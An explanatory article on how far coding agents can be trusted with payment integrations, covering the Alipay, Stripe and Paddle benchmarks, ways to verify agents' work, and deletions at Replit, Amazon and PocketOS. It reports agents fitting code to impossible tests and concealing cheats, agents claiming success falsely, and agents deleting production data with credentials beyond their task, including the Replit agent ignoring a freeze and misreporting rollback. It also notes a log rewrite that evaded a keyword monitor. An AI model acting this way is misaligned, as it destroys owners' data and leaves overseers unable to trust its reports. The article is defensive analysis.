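Benchi writes that the first sign of a fault is often a support ticket a week later from someone who paid and got nothing. Some faults never lead to a ticket, since few customers complain about receiving 200 requests for the price of 100. His cases come from his own reviews, and he does not report how common such faults are.

He attributes them to business rules that nobody wrote down. An agent can learn from the documentation how to detect a failed renewal, but not how long the site's owner wants to let people use the site without paying.

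### What Alipay's test found

*Alipay-PIBench* (Ying, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can meet requirements like these. A team at Ant Group, the company behind Alipay, released the benchmark in July 2026. Each of its nine projects combines one Alipay product with existing software, such as a system for gym memberships or doctors' appointments. Every project has two tasks, for a total of 18. In the basic task, the agent adds a payment method, and in the hardening task, it has to make an existing, working integration safe.

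The basic gym task is close to what the example site needs. The existing code only creates an order. The agent has to create the payment on the server, reject invalid notifications, process repeated ones only once, and start the membership after the server receives a trusted confirmation.

Six models attempted each task in Claude Code, with and without written guidance from Alipay. The guidance describes Alipay's products and common pitfalls and includes code examples, but not solutions to the tasks.

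| Model | Average without guidance | Average with guidance | Lowest task score with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.6% | 91.4% | 65.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.6% | 87.1% | 59.1% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 66.7% | 82.2% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 64.7% | 75.8% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 63.4% | 75.2% | 40.0% |
| MiniMax M3 | 60.6% | 68.6% | 46.5% |

With guidance, the models' average scores ranged from 68.58% to 91.37%. Opus 4.8's lowest score was for hardening in-app payment, the hardest product overall. Ying and colleagues explain that the original app took bookings online but payments offline, so agents had to add a payment step to a process built without one.

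Guidance raised scores by 10.31 percentage points on average and helped in 101 of the 108 combinations of model and task. It helped most where a model had done badly without it. For example, Kimi K2.7 Code went from 31% to 79% on hardening pre-authorisation, in which a merchant holds money on an account before taking the final payment. Alipay wrote both the guidance and the marking scheme, so the gain may be smaller on an independent test.

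The scores are weighted averages of passed checks:

score = Σ (weight × share of checks passed) / Σ weights

The sum covers each kind of check that a task uses. Integration tests, which run the software against a real or simulated payment processor, and end-to-end tests, which go through the software as a user would, each have a weight of 2. Checks that read the code without running it, tests of small pieces of code, and an AI model's assessment each have a weight of 1.

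A serious fault may barely lower the score under this formula. Suppose a task uses every kind of check except unit tests, so the weights add up to 6, and it has 20 integration tests. If a solution fails only the test for repeated notifications, and so credits customers twice, it loses (2/6) × (1/20), or 1.7 percentage points, and still scores 98.3%.

For the same reason, Opus 4.8's average of 91% does not mean it has a 91% chance of producing a fully correct integration. The average would be 91% if 91% of its attempts were perfect and the rest scored zero, but it could also be 91% if every attempt missed a few checks and none was fully correct. Ying and colleagues do not report the share of fully correct attempts. Only three of the 108 combinations average 100% with guidance, two of them from Opus 4.8, so at least one attempt lost marks in each of the other 105. Some of those marks may have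 been lost to grading errors, which the formula counts as failures.

Agents often wrote the expected parts of an integration without connecting them into a payment that worked. On basic tasks with guidance, they passed 93% of the checks that only read the code but 73% of the integration tests. For basic in-app payment, they passed 83% of the code checks and 39% of the integration tests.

On hardening tasks, the integrations passed 97% of the end-to-end tests, but the AI assessment found they met only 61% of its requirements, which cover matters such as payment safety and consistent records. An owner who clicked through these sites would mostly have seen nothing wrong. On basic pre-authorisation, by contrast, the code passed 96% of the AI assessment but only 39% of the end-to-end tests, so a review of the code alone would have missed most of the failures. These comparisons are rough, because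 each kind of check covers different requirements and AI assessments of code are known to be noisy.

### What Stripe's test found

*Can AI agents build real Stripe integrations?* (Liang and Ho, March 2026) describes a benchmark of 11 environments, each with a code base, a database and working test keys. Most of the graders are programs that send requests to the finished software or click through its pages. Some also inspect the records in Stripe's test mode. For example, after an agent makes a test purchase, the grader can look for a successful checkout session. Such a record is better evidence than the code alone, because it exists only if the purchase worked.

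Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 92% on four tasks involving both the server and the web pages. GPT-5.2 averaged 73% on two problem sets about particular Stripe products. In one set, agents correctly worked out over 80% of the settings behind 20 ready-made checkout pages. With so few tasks, a complete failure on one would lower the first average by 25 points and the second by 50. InfoQ's *Stripe Benchmark Shows AI Agents Build Integrations but Struggle with Validation* notes that Stripe gives no overall success rate.

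Liang and Ho write that for businesses that use Stripe, "a mostly correct integration is a failure". This standard is stricter than what their averages measure, and they do not report how many attempts met it.

Some failures had little to do with payments. One agent could not type into a checkout form because the browser had lost its place, and it gave up even though refreshing the page would have fixed this. Other agents took an error message from Stripe as proof that their code worked. InfoQ quotes practitioners who say many tests of agents leave out idempotency, retries and excessive permissions. Alipay's hardening tasks do cover repeated messages and requests, which makes them more relevant to the faults described above.

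### Outdated designs

Agents also tend to choose old ways of connecting to a processor. In their keynote, Bu and Rajpurkar showed Claude Code recommending a subscription interface that Stripe had marked for replacement in 2019, then using an old card form that does not support many of the payment methods European customers prefer. Bu said that agents consistently recommend PaymentIntents, which requires the site to manage much of the payment process itself, although the newer Checkout Sessions handle prices and tax for the site. She blamed outdated training data, such as old documentation and forum posts.

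An old design may work for years, but it relies on the site's own code to meet more of the requirements, so later changes can break it in more places.

Stripe's *You can't whisper at an AI agent* reports about a dozen attempts in early 2026 to correct this. Agents ignored warnings that Stripe added to its replies, and they almost never opened the files of advice in its software packages. When Stripe refused requests that used an outdated version, agents reliably noticed the error and corrected the version. Instructions that an agent loaded topic by topic worked roughly 10% better than one long file. Stripe gives no sample sizes, but Alipay's larger comparison also found a clear benefit from written guidance. An owner can easily apply this by loading the processor's current instructions before the agent touches any payment code.

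### Results with later models

Paddle (2026) tested 17 models on ten tasks that included checkout, webhooks and subscription changes. In the 24 July run, its group of leading models, which included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, averaged 97% without guidance and 99% with it. A group of smaller models rose from 82% to 99% with guidance. GPT-5.6 scored 100% with guidance, which under Paddle's rules means it met every criterion on every task.

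That is the best published result, and it suggests that leading models with current instructions can now do routine payment work. But ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%. Paddle also excludes crashed attempts from its averages, although a crash halfway through a change could break a live site. Its criteria include correct requests and working code, but its published summary mentions no tests with duplicate or forged messages.

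Alipay, Stripe and Paddle all tested agents on their own products. They know well how integrations fail, and each published unflattering results along with the good ones. But they also benefit if developers believe that agents can integrate their products easily and that the companies' guidance helps. Stripe thanks Anthropic, whose model scored the 92%, for collaborating on the tests. Alipay and Stripe have released their benchmarks, so outsiders can repeat the tests, but future models may be trained on the tasks and score higher without being more reliable.

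## How a change is checked, by the agent and by others

Unlike these benchmarks, a live site has no marking scheme, so the agent or the owner has to check whether a change worked, and that check can be wrong. Some tasks in Stripe's benchmark required agents to upgrade the library (a package of ready-made code) that a server uses to communicate with Stripe. The new version was incompatible with the old one, but the site's behaviour had to stay the same. According to Liang and Ho, some agents tested their upgrades by sending requests about customers who did not exist, then took Stripe's error message as proof of success.

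The errors showed only that the server was running and could reach Stripe. Without a real customer, the code that processes customer records had no data to process, so the checks would have missed a fault there. In a more successful run, the agent wrote scripts to create test data and used that data in its checks. An agent that has just created two subscribers at $10 a month can check that a revenue report shows $20.

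### Four kinds of evidence

| Evidence that a change works | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | What the agent did and how it checked | Anything the agent misunderstood, skipped or left out |
| Tests the agent wrote | The code does what the agent intended | A wrong intention, which affects the code and the test alike |
| Tests the agent could not alter | The code meets requirements that someone set in advance | Requirements nobody wrote down, and code fitted to the tests |
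| Outcomes recorded outside the site, such as the processor's ledger | What customers actually paid | Faults that leave no trace in that record |

Suppose the agent adds the $100 annual plan but enters the price as 1000, when the payment processor counts in cents and needs 10000. The plan goes on sale for $10, and the agent reports that it is live. The agent's own test buys the plan and passes, because the agent repeated its mistake and wrote the test to check for a charge of 1000. A test that the owner wrote beforehand, requiring a $100 charge, would catch the error. Without that test, the processor's ledger still shows the $10 payments, but someone has to compare them with the intended price.

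An agent's report that it has finished a task can be unreliable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes 1,750 runs in which four models attempted 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every run, but an outside check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them.

The owner can check the agent's own tests with little effort by also running each new one on the old code. A test for a repaired fault should fail there. If it passes, it does not detect the fault.

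### Agents that fit the code to the tests

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) gave agents short programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions or each other. No correct solution could pass, so every pass was a cheat. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 tasks (22%), compared with 3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 2% for Claude Haiku 5.5. The agents were free to edit the tests, but none of the cheats left an edited test behind. In each case, the agent changed the code to fit the impossible test, a method that would work just as well if the agent could read the tests but not edit them.

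The same could happen on the example site if the owner raises the price to $12 and forgets to update an old test that requires $10. An agent could pass the test by making the code return $10 only for the test's customer. Real customers would pay the right price, but the owner would not learn that the test conflicts with her instructions.

Adding one sentence to the instructions reduced Sonnet's cheating on the same 60 tasks. Its cheats fell from 22 to 8 when it was told that an AI reviewer would read the session, to 6 when it was told that a human would review it, and to 1 when it was told not to special-case tests. Its honest passes on the original tasks did not change. The tasks were short exercises, so the effect may be weaker over months of work on a website.

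When asked for a final report to the user, the agents disclosed all 55 cheats in the main study. Before that, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned none of their 52. An owner should therefore end each job by asking the agent what it changed and what she needs to know.

Not every model's answer is reliable. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tended to cheat and conceal misbehaviour. While measuring the model's time horizon, METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

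The treatment of these attempts changes the 50% time horizon enormously:

| How METR counts a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. An owner comparing agents can learn little from a benchmark score unless the tester explains how it looked for cheating and how it counted any it found.

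Agents can also pass every visible test and still build software that does not work as a whole. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) set agents 30 large programming tasks, including a database and an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features but not the tests that combined those features. They passed nearly all the visible tests but far fewer of the hidden ones. With Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000 lines. One agent, asked to write a compiler (a program that translates code), instead produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

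Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as a measure of gaming, but an agent would also produce a gap if it honestly tried to make features work together and failed. The owner has the same problem either way. On the example site, separate tests of discounts, annual plans and refunds could all pass even though the site refunded the full $100 to a customer who had bought the annual plan at half price.

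*The Verification Horizon* (2026) documents an agent that searched GitHub for the exact title of a fault to find information about the published fix. This shortcut can inflate benchmark scores, but it matters less to the owner of a private website because there is no published fix.

### What passing tests leave out

Code that passes a benchmark's tests is often still rejected by the maintainers who decide which changes enter an open-source project. In a March study, METR (2026) had four maintainers review 296 AI-written changes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming problems. They also reviewed human-written changes, without knowing which were which. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the benchmark's tests. The estimate accounts for the reviewers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written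 changes that the projects had merged.

Some changes were rejected for style, and others because they broke other code or did not solve the problem. Untidy code may not affect customers immediately, but it makes the agent's next change harder. The share of changes rejected may be lower for current agents, because the agents tested had no chance to respond to feedback and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025.

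A maintainer's approval doesn't prove that a change works either. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) re-ran 30 agent-written changes that were described as making software faster. Maintainers had merged all 30, and each included changes to tests. By the team's criterion, 18 achieved the claimed improvement, 3 fell short of it, and 9 made no significant improvement or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 also altered the software's behaviour on inputs that the tests did not cover.

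The team also examined what predicted acceptance across 1,262 such changes. Acceptance rose from about a third to 70% with the agent's track record in the project, while changes that came with tests were accepted no more often than others. Trusting a familiar contributor saves time but gives little protection against the occasional bad change from a usually good agent.

Stricter tests catch more faults but can also reject good work. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a project that strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified. About a fifth of the solutions that had passed, 2,184 of 11,041, then failed. Before that evaluation, the project had to revise or remove its new tests for 53 of the 500 problems because they depended on details of one particular solution. OpenAI has also found that tests written to check one specific change can be too strict for judging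 other solutions. A payment test should therefore check a result, such as one payment adding exactly 100 requests, and leave the agent free to choose how the code achieves it.

### Human review when changes multiply

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Among the 564 developers with enough data, the monthly average more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

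Human review did not keep up with the total number of pull requests, which grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

He and colleagues describe the merge and revert rates as stable, although the merge rate fell from 91% to 85%. A revert undoes a merged change, so a stable revert rate is evidence against a sudden, large increase in changes bad enough to undo. It is much weaker evidence that quality held up, because it misses faults that nobody notices or that developers fix without undoing the change.

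Suppose 2% of changes are faulty and developers notice and revert half of them, so the revert rate is 1%. If the faulty share doubles to 4% and hurried reviewers and users notice only a quarter of the faults, the revert rate is still 1%, but the share of changes with an undetected fault rises from 1% to 3%. If the number of changes also doubles, six times as many faults remain in the software.

He and colleagues acknowledge that revert rates miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems. They found no sign that developers opened unusually many bug fixes in the two weeks after an AI-written change, but they could not tell whether a fix touched the same files as that change. They estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The data do not show whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

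Reviewers seem cautious about AI-written code when surveyed, but they can be less careful in practice. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), they were less willing to accept an AI-written change than a human-written one when both had passed the automated tests. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers merged some agent-written changes that introduced new security warnings, with no visible discussion of security. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source AI projects, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. For people who run fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

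If the owner of the example site has an hour a day for review and each change takes ten minutes, she can review 6 of the 20. He et al. advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review. She could reserve most of the hour for changes to payments, logins and stored data, and use the rest to review a random sample of the others. The sample would help her learn whether her rule lets serious faults through.

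### Review by a second model

A second AI model can read all 20 changes and can be good at spotting cheats. In Ghosh's study, a separate copy of Sonnet 5.5 reviewed the work and caught all 55 cheats, while a set of fixed rules caught only 27. The reviewer also flagged 5 of 202 honest runs. Sonnet had written most of the cheats, so this is evidence that a model can recognise misconduct by another copy of itself. But the cheats were plain special cases, and the reviewer was looking for cheating.

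A fault is harder for the reviewer to catch if it comes from a misunderstanding that the reviewer and the agent share, perhaps from the same training data. Suppose that six of the site's 600 monthly changes (1%) are faulty. If the reviewer misses 10% of faults regardless of cause, an average of 0.6 faults get through each month. If half of the faults come from shared misunderstandings, and the reviewer misses all of those and 10% of the rest, the average rises to 3.3.

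Using a model from another company may reduce the overlap, but the owner can do more by giving the reviewer information the first agent lacked, such as the processor's current documentation, her own written business rules and the results of test purchases. The reviewer also needs a record of the agent's actions that the agent cannot edit. In a scripted demonstration by Ghosh, rewriting the agent's own log hid two actions from a simple keyword checker, but a record kept outside the agent's reach still contained them. Sonnet never altered its log in 40 trial runs, so the separate record is a precaution against a possible but uncommon fault.

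Agreement between two AI reviewers adds little confidence when most changes are good. In an example from Jarmak, two reviewers each pass 90 of 100 items and agree on 90 of the 100. Two reviewers that each passed 90% of items at random would agree on about 82, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Two reviewers that passed everything would always agree, even though they would not detect any bad changes.

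A more useful test is to plant known faults on staging, such as a webhook handler with no signature check, and count how many the reviewer finds. If it finds 20 out of 20, its true miss rate for faults like these could still be as high as about 14%.

### A daily reconciliation

Reconciliation compares two separate records of the same events. Jarmak recommends it for any agent action that affects an outside system, with someone responsible for resolving the differences. For the example site, the records are the processor's list of payments and the database's list of each month of access or pack of requests the site has granted.

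Every night, a program uses a read-only key to download the previous day's successful payments. It matches each payment to a delivery by checkout session or invoice number, then checks the amount and currency against a price list that the owner maintains. The agent that changes the site must not be able to edit this program or the price list, because it could then hide a mismatch, just as it could weaken a test.

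On a normal day, the site has about 67 renewals and 50 new checkouts. Suppose the processor lists 117 payments and the database lists 117 deliveries. The totals agree, but matching the individual records turns up five problems:

| Mismatch | Cases | Likely fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment without a delivery | 1 | The webhook failed | Deliver the purchase |
| Second payment for the same month, without a delivery | 1 | A billing program charged the card twice | Refund one payment |
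| One payment with two deliveries | 1 | The site credited a repeated message twice | Remove the extra credit |
| Delivery without a payment | 1 | The site accepted a forged message or delivered before a bank payment arrived | Investigate, then end access if unpaid |
| Payment below the listed price | 1 | The server accepted a price from the browser, or the agent changed it | Correct the price |

The totals agree because the two missing deliveries and the two surplus ones cancel out. The delivery for a payment made just before midnight may be recorded the next day, so the program should check again before it reports a mismatch.

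This comparison misses subscribers who keep their access after a failed renewal, because a failed renewal produces neither a payment nor a new delivery. To find them, the program also has to compare everyone who has access with the processor's list of paid subscriptions. This second comparison also finds people who cancelled on the site but whose cards the processor will keep charging.

An empty list of mismatches might mean that all the records match or that the program did not run, so the nightly message should include the number of records compared. The owner can also test the program by deleting the delivery record of one of her own purchases and checking that the purchase appears on the list.

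Reconciling payments with deliveries, even when done correctly, cannot detect sales that a fault prevented. If the subscribe button stops working, the site has no new payments and no new deliveries, so the two lists still match. An alarm for unusually few sales would catch a complete failure, but it would miss a fault that blocked only the 5% of customers who use a particular card. With an average of 50 checkouts a day, that fault would block two or three sales a day, while random variation alone would often move the count by seven or more.

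The ledger also cannot show whether a customer could use what the site delivered. The database may record an active subscription while the page for submitting requests fails to load. Making a small real purchase each day and then submitting a request through the site would test this. Neither this test nor the ledger check would find exposed personal data, rising AI bills or a promise the agent made to a customer.

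Reconciliation also finds faults only after they have affected someone. A pricing error that starts just after the nightly run could affect all 117 of the next day's payments. Running reconciliation hourly would reduce that to about five. A canary release, which gives a change to a small share of users first, could reduce it further.

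## Destructive actions, permissions and recovery

A canary release cannot limit the damage from a command that deletes the database, because all customers share the same data. Agents reportedly issued commands of this kind at Replit in July 2025, at Amazon in December 2025 and at PocketOS in April 2026. In each case, the damage depended on several faults occurring together, most of which people had introduced before the agent began its task.

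### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells a service that lets people build and host software by describing what they want to an agent. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software companies, spent nine days building an app with it. According to SaaStr, the agent then deleted a live database of 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. This happened during a freeze, when Lemkin had forbidden all changes.

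The app used one database for both development and live data, so a command meant for development data could affect live records, which Lemkin had not realised. The freeze was only an instruction to the agent. Lemkin gave eleven warnings in capitals, but Replit had no setting to enforce them. When some database queries came back empty, the agent ran `npm run db:push`, according to its own later text in 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*. Commands with that name usually change a database's structure to match the description in the code.

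The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he recovered the data himself. The Stack quotes Replit documentation that already described a rollback covering database changes.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) that an agent in development had deleted production data, and wrote that this "should never be possible". The evidence for the warnings and the empty queries comes from Lemkin's account and from text the agent produced. According to TechTarget, Masad also said that the agent did not have the right internal documents, which may explain its false claim about the rollback. Replit responded with separate databases for development and production, easier restores and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

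### Kiro, December 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a coding agent called Kiro and uses it internally. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro change a system that customers use to track their AWS spending. According to four unnamed people, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the running software and settings behind the service, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees said that AI tools received the same permissions as their operators, and that the engineers had not required the usual approval from a second person.

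In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls" and said the interruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and led to no customer inquiries. Amazon called the interruption brief but gave no duration, and it did not mention a deletion, so the claims of a deletion and a 13-hour interruption come only from the newspaper's sources. Both sides agree that the permissions were too broad, since Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

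The newspaper also reported an earlier outage involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere within Amazon, so Amazon's public dispute with the newspaper is mainly about which part of the company the event affected.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes how Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database.

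The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it found a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files, at the hosting company Railway. It used an API token it had found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account. Railway's API accepted the deletion without requiring confirmation. This also deleted the volume's backups, and the whole operation took nine seconds.

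The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars whose bookings no longer existed. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the rental firms rebuild their bookings from Stripe payments, calendars and emails.

Railway confirms the token and the deletion. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that its dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours, while an older API route deleted them immediately. The agent had used the older route. Crane quotes Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as replying to him that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". According to Tom's Hardware, Cooper later told Crane that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full.

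The two accounts differ on several points:

| Question | Crane, about 30 hours after the deletion | Railway, later |
|---|---|---|
| Could the token have been narrower? | No, every token had full access | Yes, Railway offered tokens for a single workspace, project or environment |
| Where were the backups? | In the same volume as the data | The deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable, but Railway also keeps disaster copies at another site |
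| Could Railway recover the data? | Railway had given no answer | Yes |

On the first question, each is partly right. A token limited to the staging environment might have stopped the deletion. But none of the three narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists is limited to one kind of operation, such as changing web addresses, which was all Crane needed. Railway also offers finer permissions, but designed them for outside apps that act for a user. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious.

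### An agent's explanation of its own mistake

The Replit agent wrote that it had "panicked" and called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". The PocketOS agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. Press reports presented both texts as confessions.

Both agents were answering a prompt. Crane asked his agent why it had deleted the volume, and Lemkin, according to Goedecke's *Do not yell at the language model*, had asked for an apology letter to Replit's support staff. A model composes its answer from the conversation, which by then includes the damage and the user's anger. It can also apologise for something it never did, as when the blog AI Weirdness got ChatGPT to apologise for having recommended a giraffe as a company's chief executive.

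*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested explanations more systematically. It had six models judge the ages of writers, told them the truth and asked them to explain their reasoning. Across 603 sessions, the study found that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a record of how the model reached its judgment. One model's explanations often mentioned stereotyping, but that does not establish that stereotyping caused the error. People also invent reasons. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) recounts a 1977 study by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, in which healthy people explained their choices with sensible reasons that had not actually guided them.

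An agent's account of what it did is more useful than its account of why, because an owner can check actions against the logs but not an explanation such as "I panicked". In Ghosh's study, agents that were asked for a final report disclosed every cheat, and the session records confirmed this. Owners still need to check factual claims before acting on them, such as the Replit agent's claim that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim.

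### Why news reports give no failure rate

Later reports are less clear about what an agent did. In March 2026, the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* linked AI tools to faults on Amazon's retail site. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, Amazon said, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, which would mean that a person made the harmful change.

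In October 2026, unnamed sources told the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet that an agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of the television show *The Challenge*. The broadcaster, TV4, blames "the human factor" and not AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. TV4's programme director says the backup failed. The raw footage survived, but the production company has to edit the season again. Because TV4 disputes that AI was to blame, the case is weak evidence about agents, though it is reasonable evidence about backups.

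Nobody can calculate a failure rate from such reports, because nobody counts how often an agent had the same access and did no harm. Twenty reported deletions would mean a rate of one in 10,000 if agents had made 200,000 risky changes, and one in 10 million if they had made 200 million. Many failures also never become public, and dramatic ones may be reported several times. For example, the AI Incident Database lists three reports for the PocketOS deletion.

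Incident records can also be wrong. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-written summary, describes permanent data loss, although Lemkin recovered the data. Crane lists earlier deletions by Cursor, but he compiled the list during a dispute with the company, so each case needs independent confirmation. Vendors' counts of incidents at rival companies also need independent confirmation.

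Collections of reports can still help an owner decide what to guard against. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 207 reports that described agents harming files or showed how they could. Of these, 44% involved overwriting files, 39% deleting files and 17% leaking secrets. A safeguard that covers only deletion would therefore miss overwriting, the most commonly reported damage. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on.

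### Limits outside the model

An instruction such as "make no changes" makes a harmful action less likely, but the agent can still carry it out. Over enough actions, an unlikely failure becomes probable. If that failure is irreversible, the agent's earlier successes do not reduce the damage. Rabanser and colleagues leave severe violations out of their average for a similar reason. An operator therefore has to remove the agent's ability to do irreversible harm, using controls that work whatever the model chooses. Crane reaches the same conclusion and calls system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model, "advisory, not enforcing".

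Suppose each of the example site's 600 monthly changes takes 50 actions, which makes 360,000 actions a year. If the actions are independent, the risk looks like this:

| Chance that one action destroys live data | Expected losses a year | Chance of at least one loss in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.6 | 97% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.36 | 30% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.036 | 3.5% |

A model that makes a tenth as many destructive mistakes moves the site down one row. If none of the agent's credentials can delete the database, the chance that it uses them to do so is zero in every row. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that, because nobody can misuse a credential that does not exist, this protection should hold however capable agents become.

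PocketOS had not given its agent the token for this task, but the agent found it. To withhold a credential, an operator has to keep it out of every file and account the agent can read.

The argument does not depend on the surrounding software mattering more than the model. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) compared the two. Agents issued destructive commands at rates of 36% to 62% across nine database systems, but only 50% to 56% across four models. However, these figures include tasks in which the agent was told to make such changes. Without those tasks, the rates varied by about 24 percentage points across systems and by about the same amount across models. The comparison for permanent loss was inconclusive.

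### Newer models and old incidents

If newer models no longer make these mistakes, outside limits might be unnecessary. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) provides good evidence for this objection. It rebuilt ten real incidents in which agents destroyed something and ran them with two current products, Claude Code (using Claude Sonnet 4.6) and OpenAI's Codex CLI (using GPT-5.6 Sol). Both ran unattended with approval requests switched off. In nine of the ten incidents, neither product did any harm in 27 sessions. In the copy of the Replit incident, both asked for permission because of the freeze.

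In the tenth, which involved placeholder files in the agent product Cowork, both products deleted files in every session. Neither model detected a hazard that passed the user's own check, such as a placeholder with the right checksum (a short code used to confirm that a file is intact). The risk was therefore concentrated in a situation that both models failed to recognize every time, and a low average failure rate would not protect an owner who happened to create it.

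An agent with a true failure rate of about one in ten could still complete 27 clean sessions. The same Sonnet model caused harm in one of three Replit sessions when it ran in the study's own agent software. These are too few sessions to tell whether Claude Code made the model safer.

Current agents also do more than their task requires. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks and altered the working environment, for example by installing software, in up to 53% of system tasks. Most of these changes would be harmless on a disposable copy, and the percentages are for the worst results. But they are far too high for an owner to rely only on the agent to stay within its task.

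### "User error, not AI error"

Amazon's defence of Kiro is stronger than it may sound, because a role that allows someone to delete a production service without a second approval also allows a tired engineer or a faulty script to delete it. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, AWS blamed a bug in automation software for a more serious 15-hour outage in October 2025. A narrower role would have prevented the Kiro incident whatever the agent tried to do. Blaming the AI could be dangerous, since it encourages managers to wait for a better model and leave the faulty permissions in place. Responsibility also has to stay with people, because a company cannot discipline a tool or ask it to pay for the damage.

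This defence explains why the deletion was possible, but not why it happened. According to the newspaper, the engineers gave Kiro a problem to solve, and it chose deletion as the solution. Calling this user error assumes the user should have expected that choice. A role that is safe for an engineer is safe partly because the engineer knows which services matter, and an agent that inherits the role may lack that knowledge.

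Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It has not published the error rates that would let others check this, and it has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells Kiro. The newspaper's sources may have had grievances, since some employees were sceptical of the company's target for AI use.

The cause can be both an overly broad permission and a bad decision by the agent. Amazon's remedy is consistent with this explanation, because it added mandatory peer review for production access, which applies to both people and agents.

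People make the same mistakes, which is a reason to limit both people and agents. Agents may need tighter limits because they act faster and more often. Abdelwahab adds that a person who notices a serious mistake usually stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going. He offers no measurements, and Railway has an interest in describing the incident this way, but the agent in his example did keep going without asking after it found a mismatched credential, and the database was lost as a result.

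### What tight limits cost

An agent that must ask permission for every action saves its owner little work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that agents are useful because they can adapt their actions to the task, and that this tempts developers to give them broad access from the start. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that a fixed set of permissions broad enough for every task will usually exceed what any single task needs.

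Permissions can instead vary by task. Because an agent's task arrives as text, software can work out what access the task needs and issue a temporary credential for it. An agent told to correct a help page would receive write access to help pages and nothing else. However, task descriptions can be ambiguous, and a manipulated description may call for more access than the owner intended. *Authorization Architectures* recommends judging such systems not only by the attacks they stop but also by how often they block legitimate work, how much they burden users and how much delay they add.

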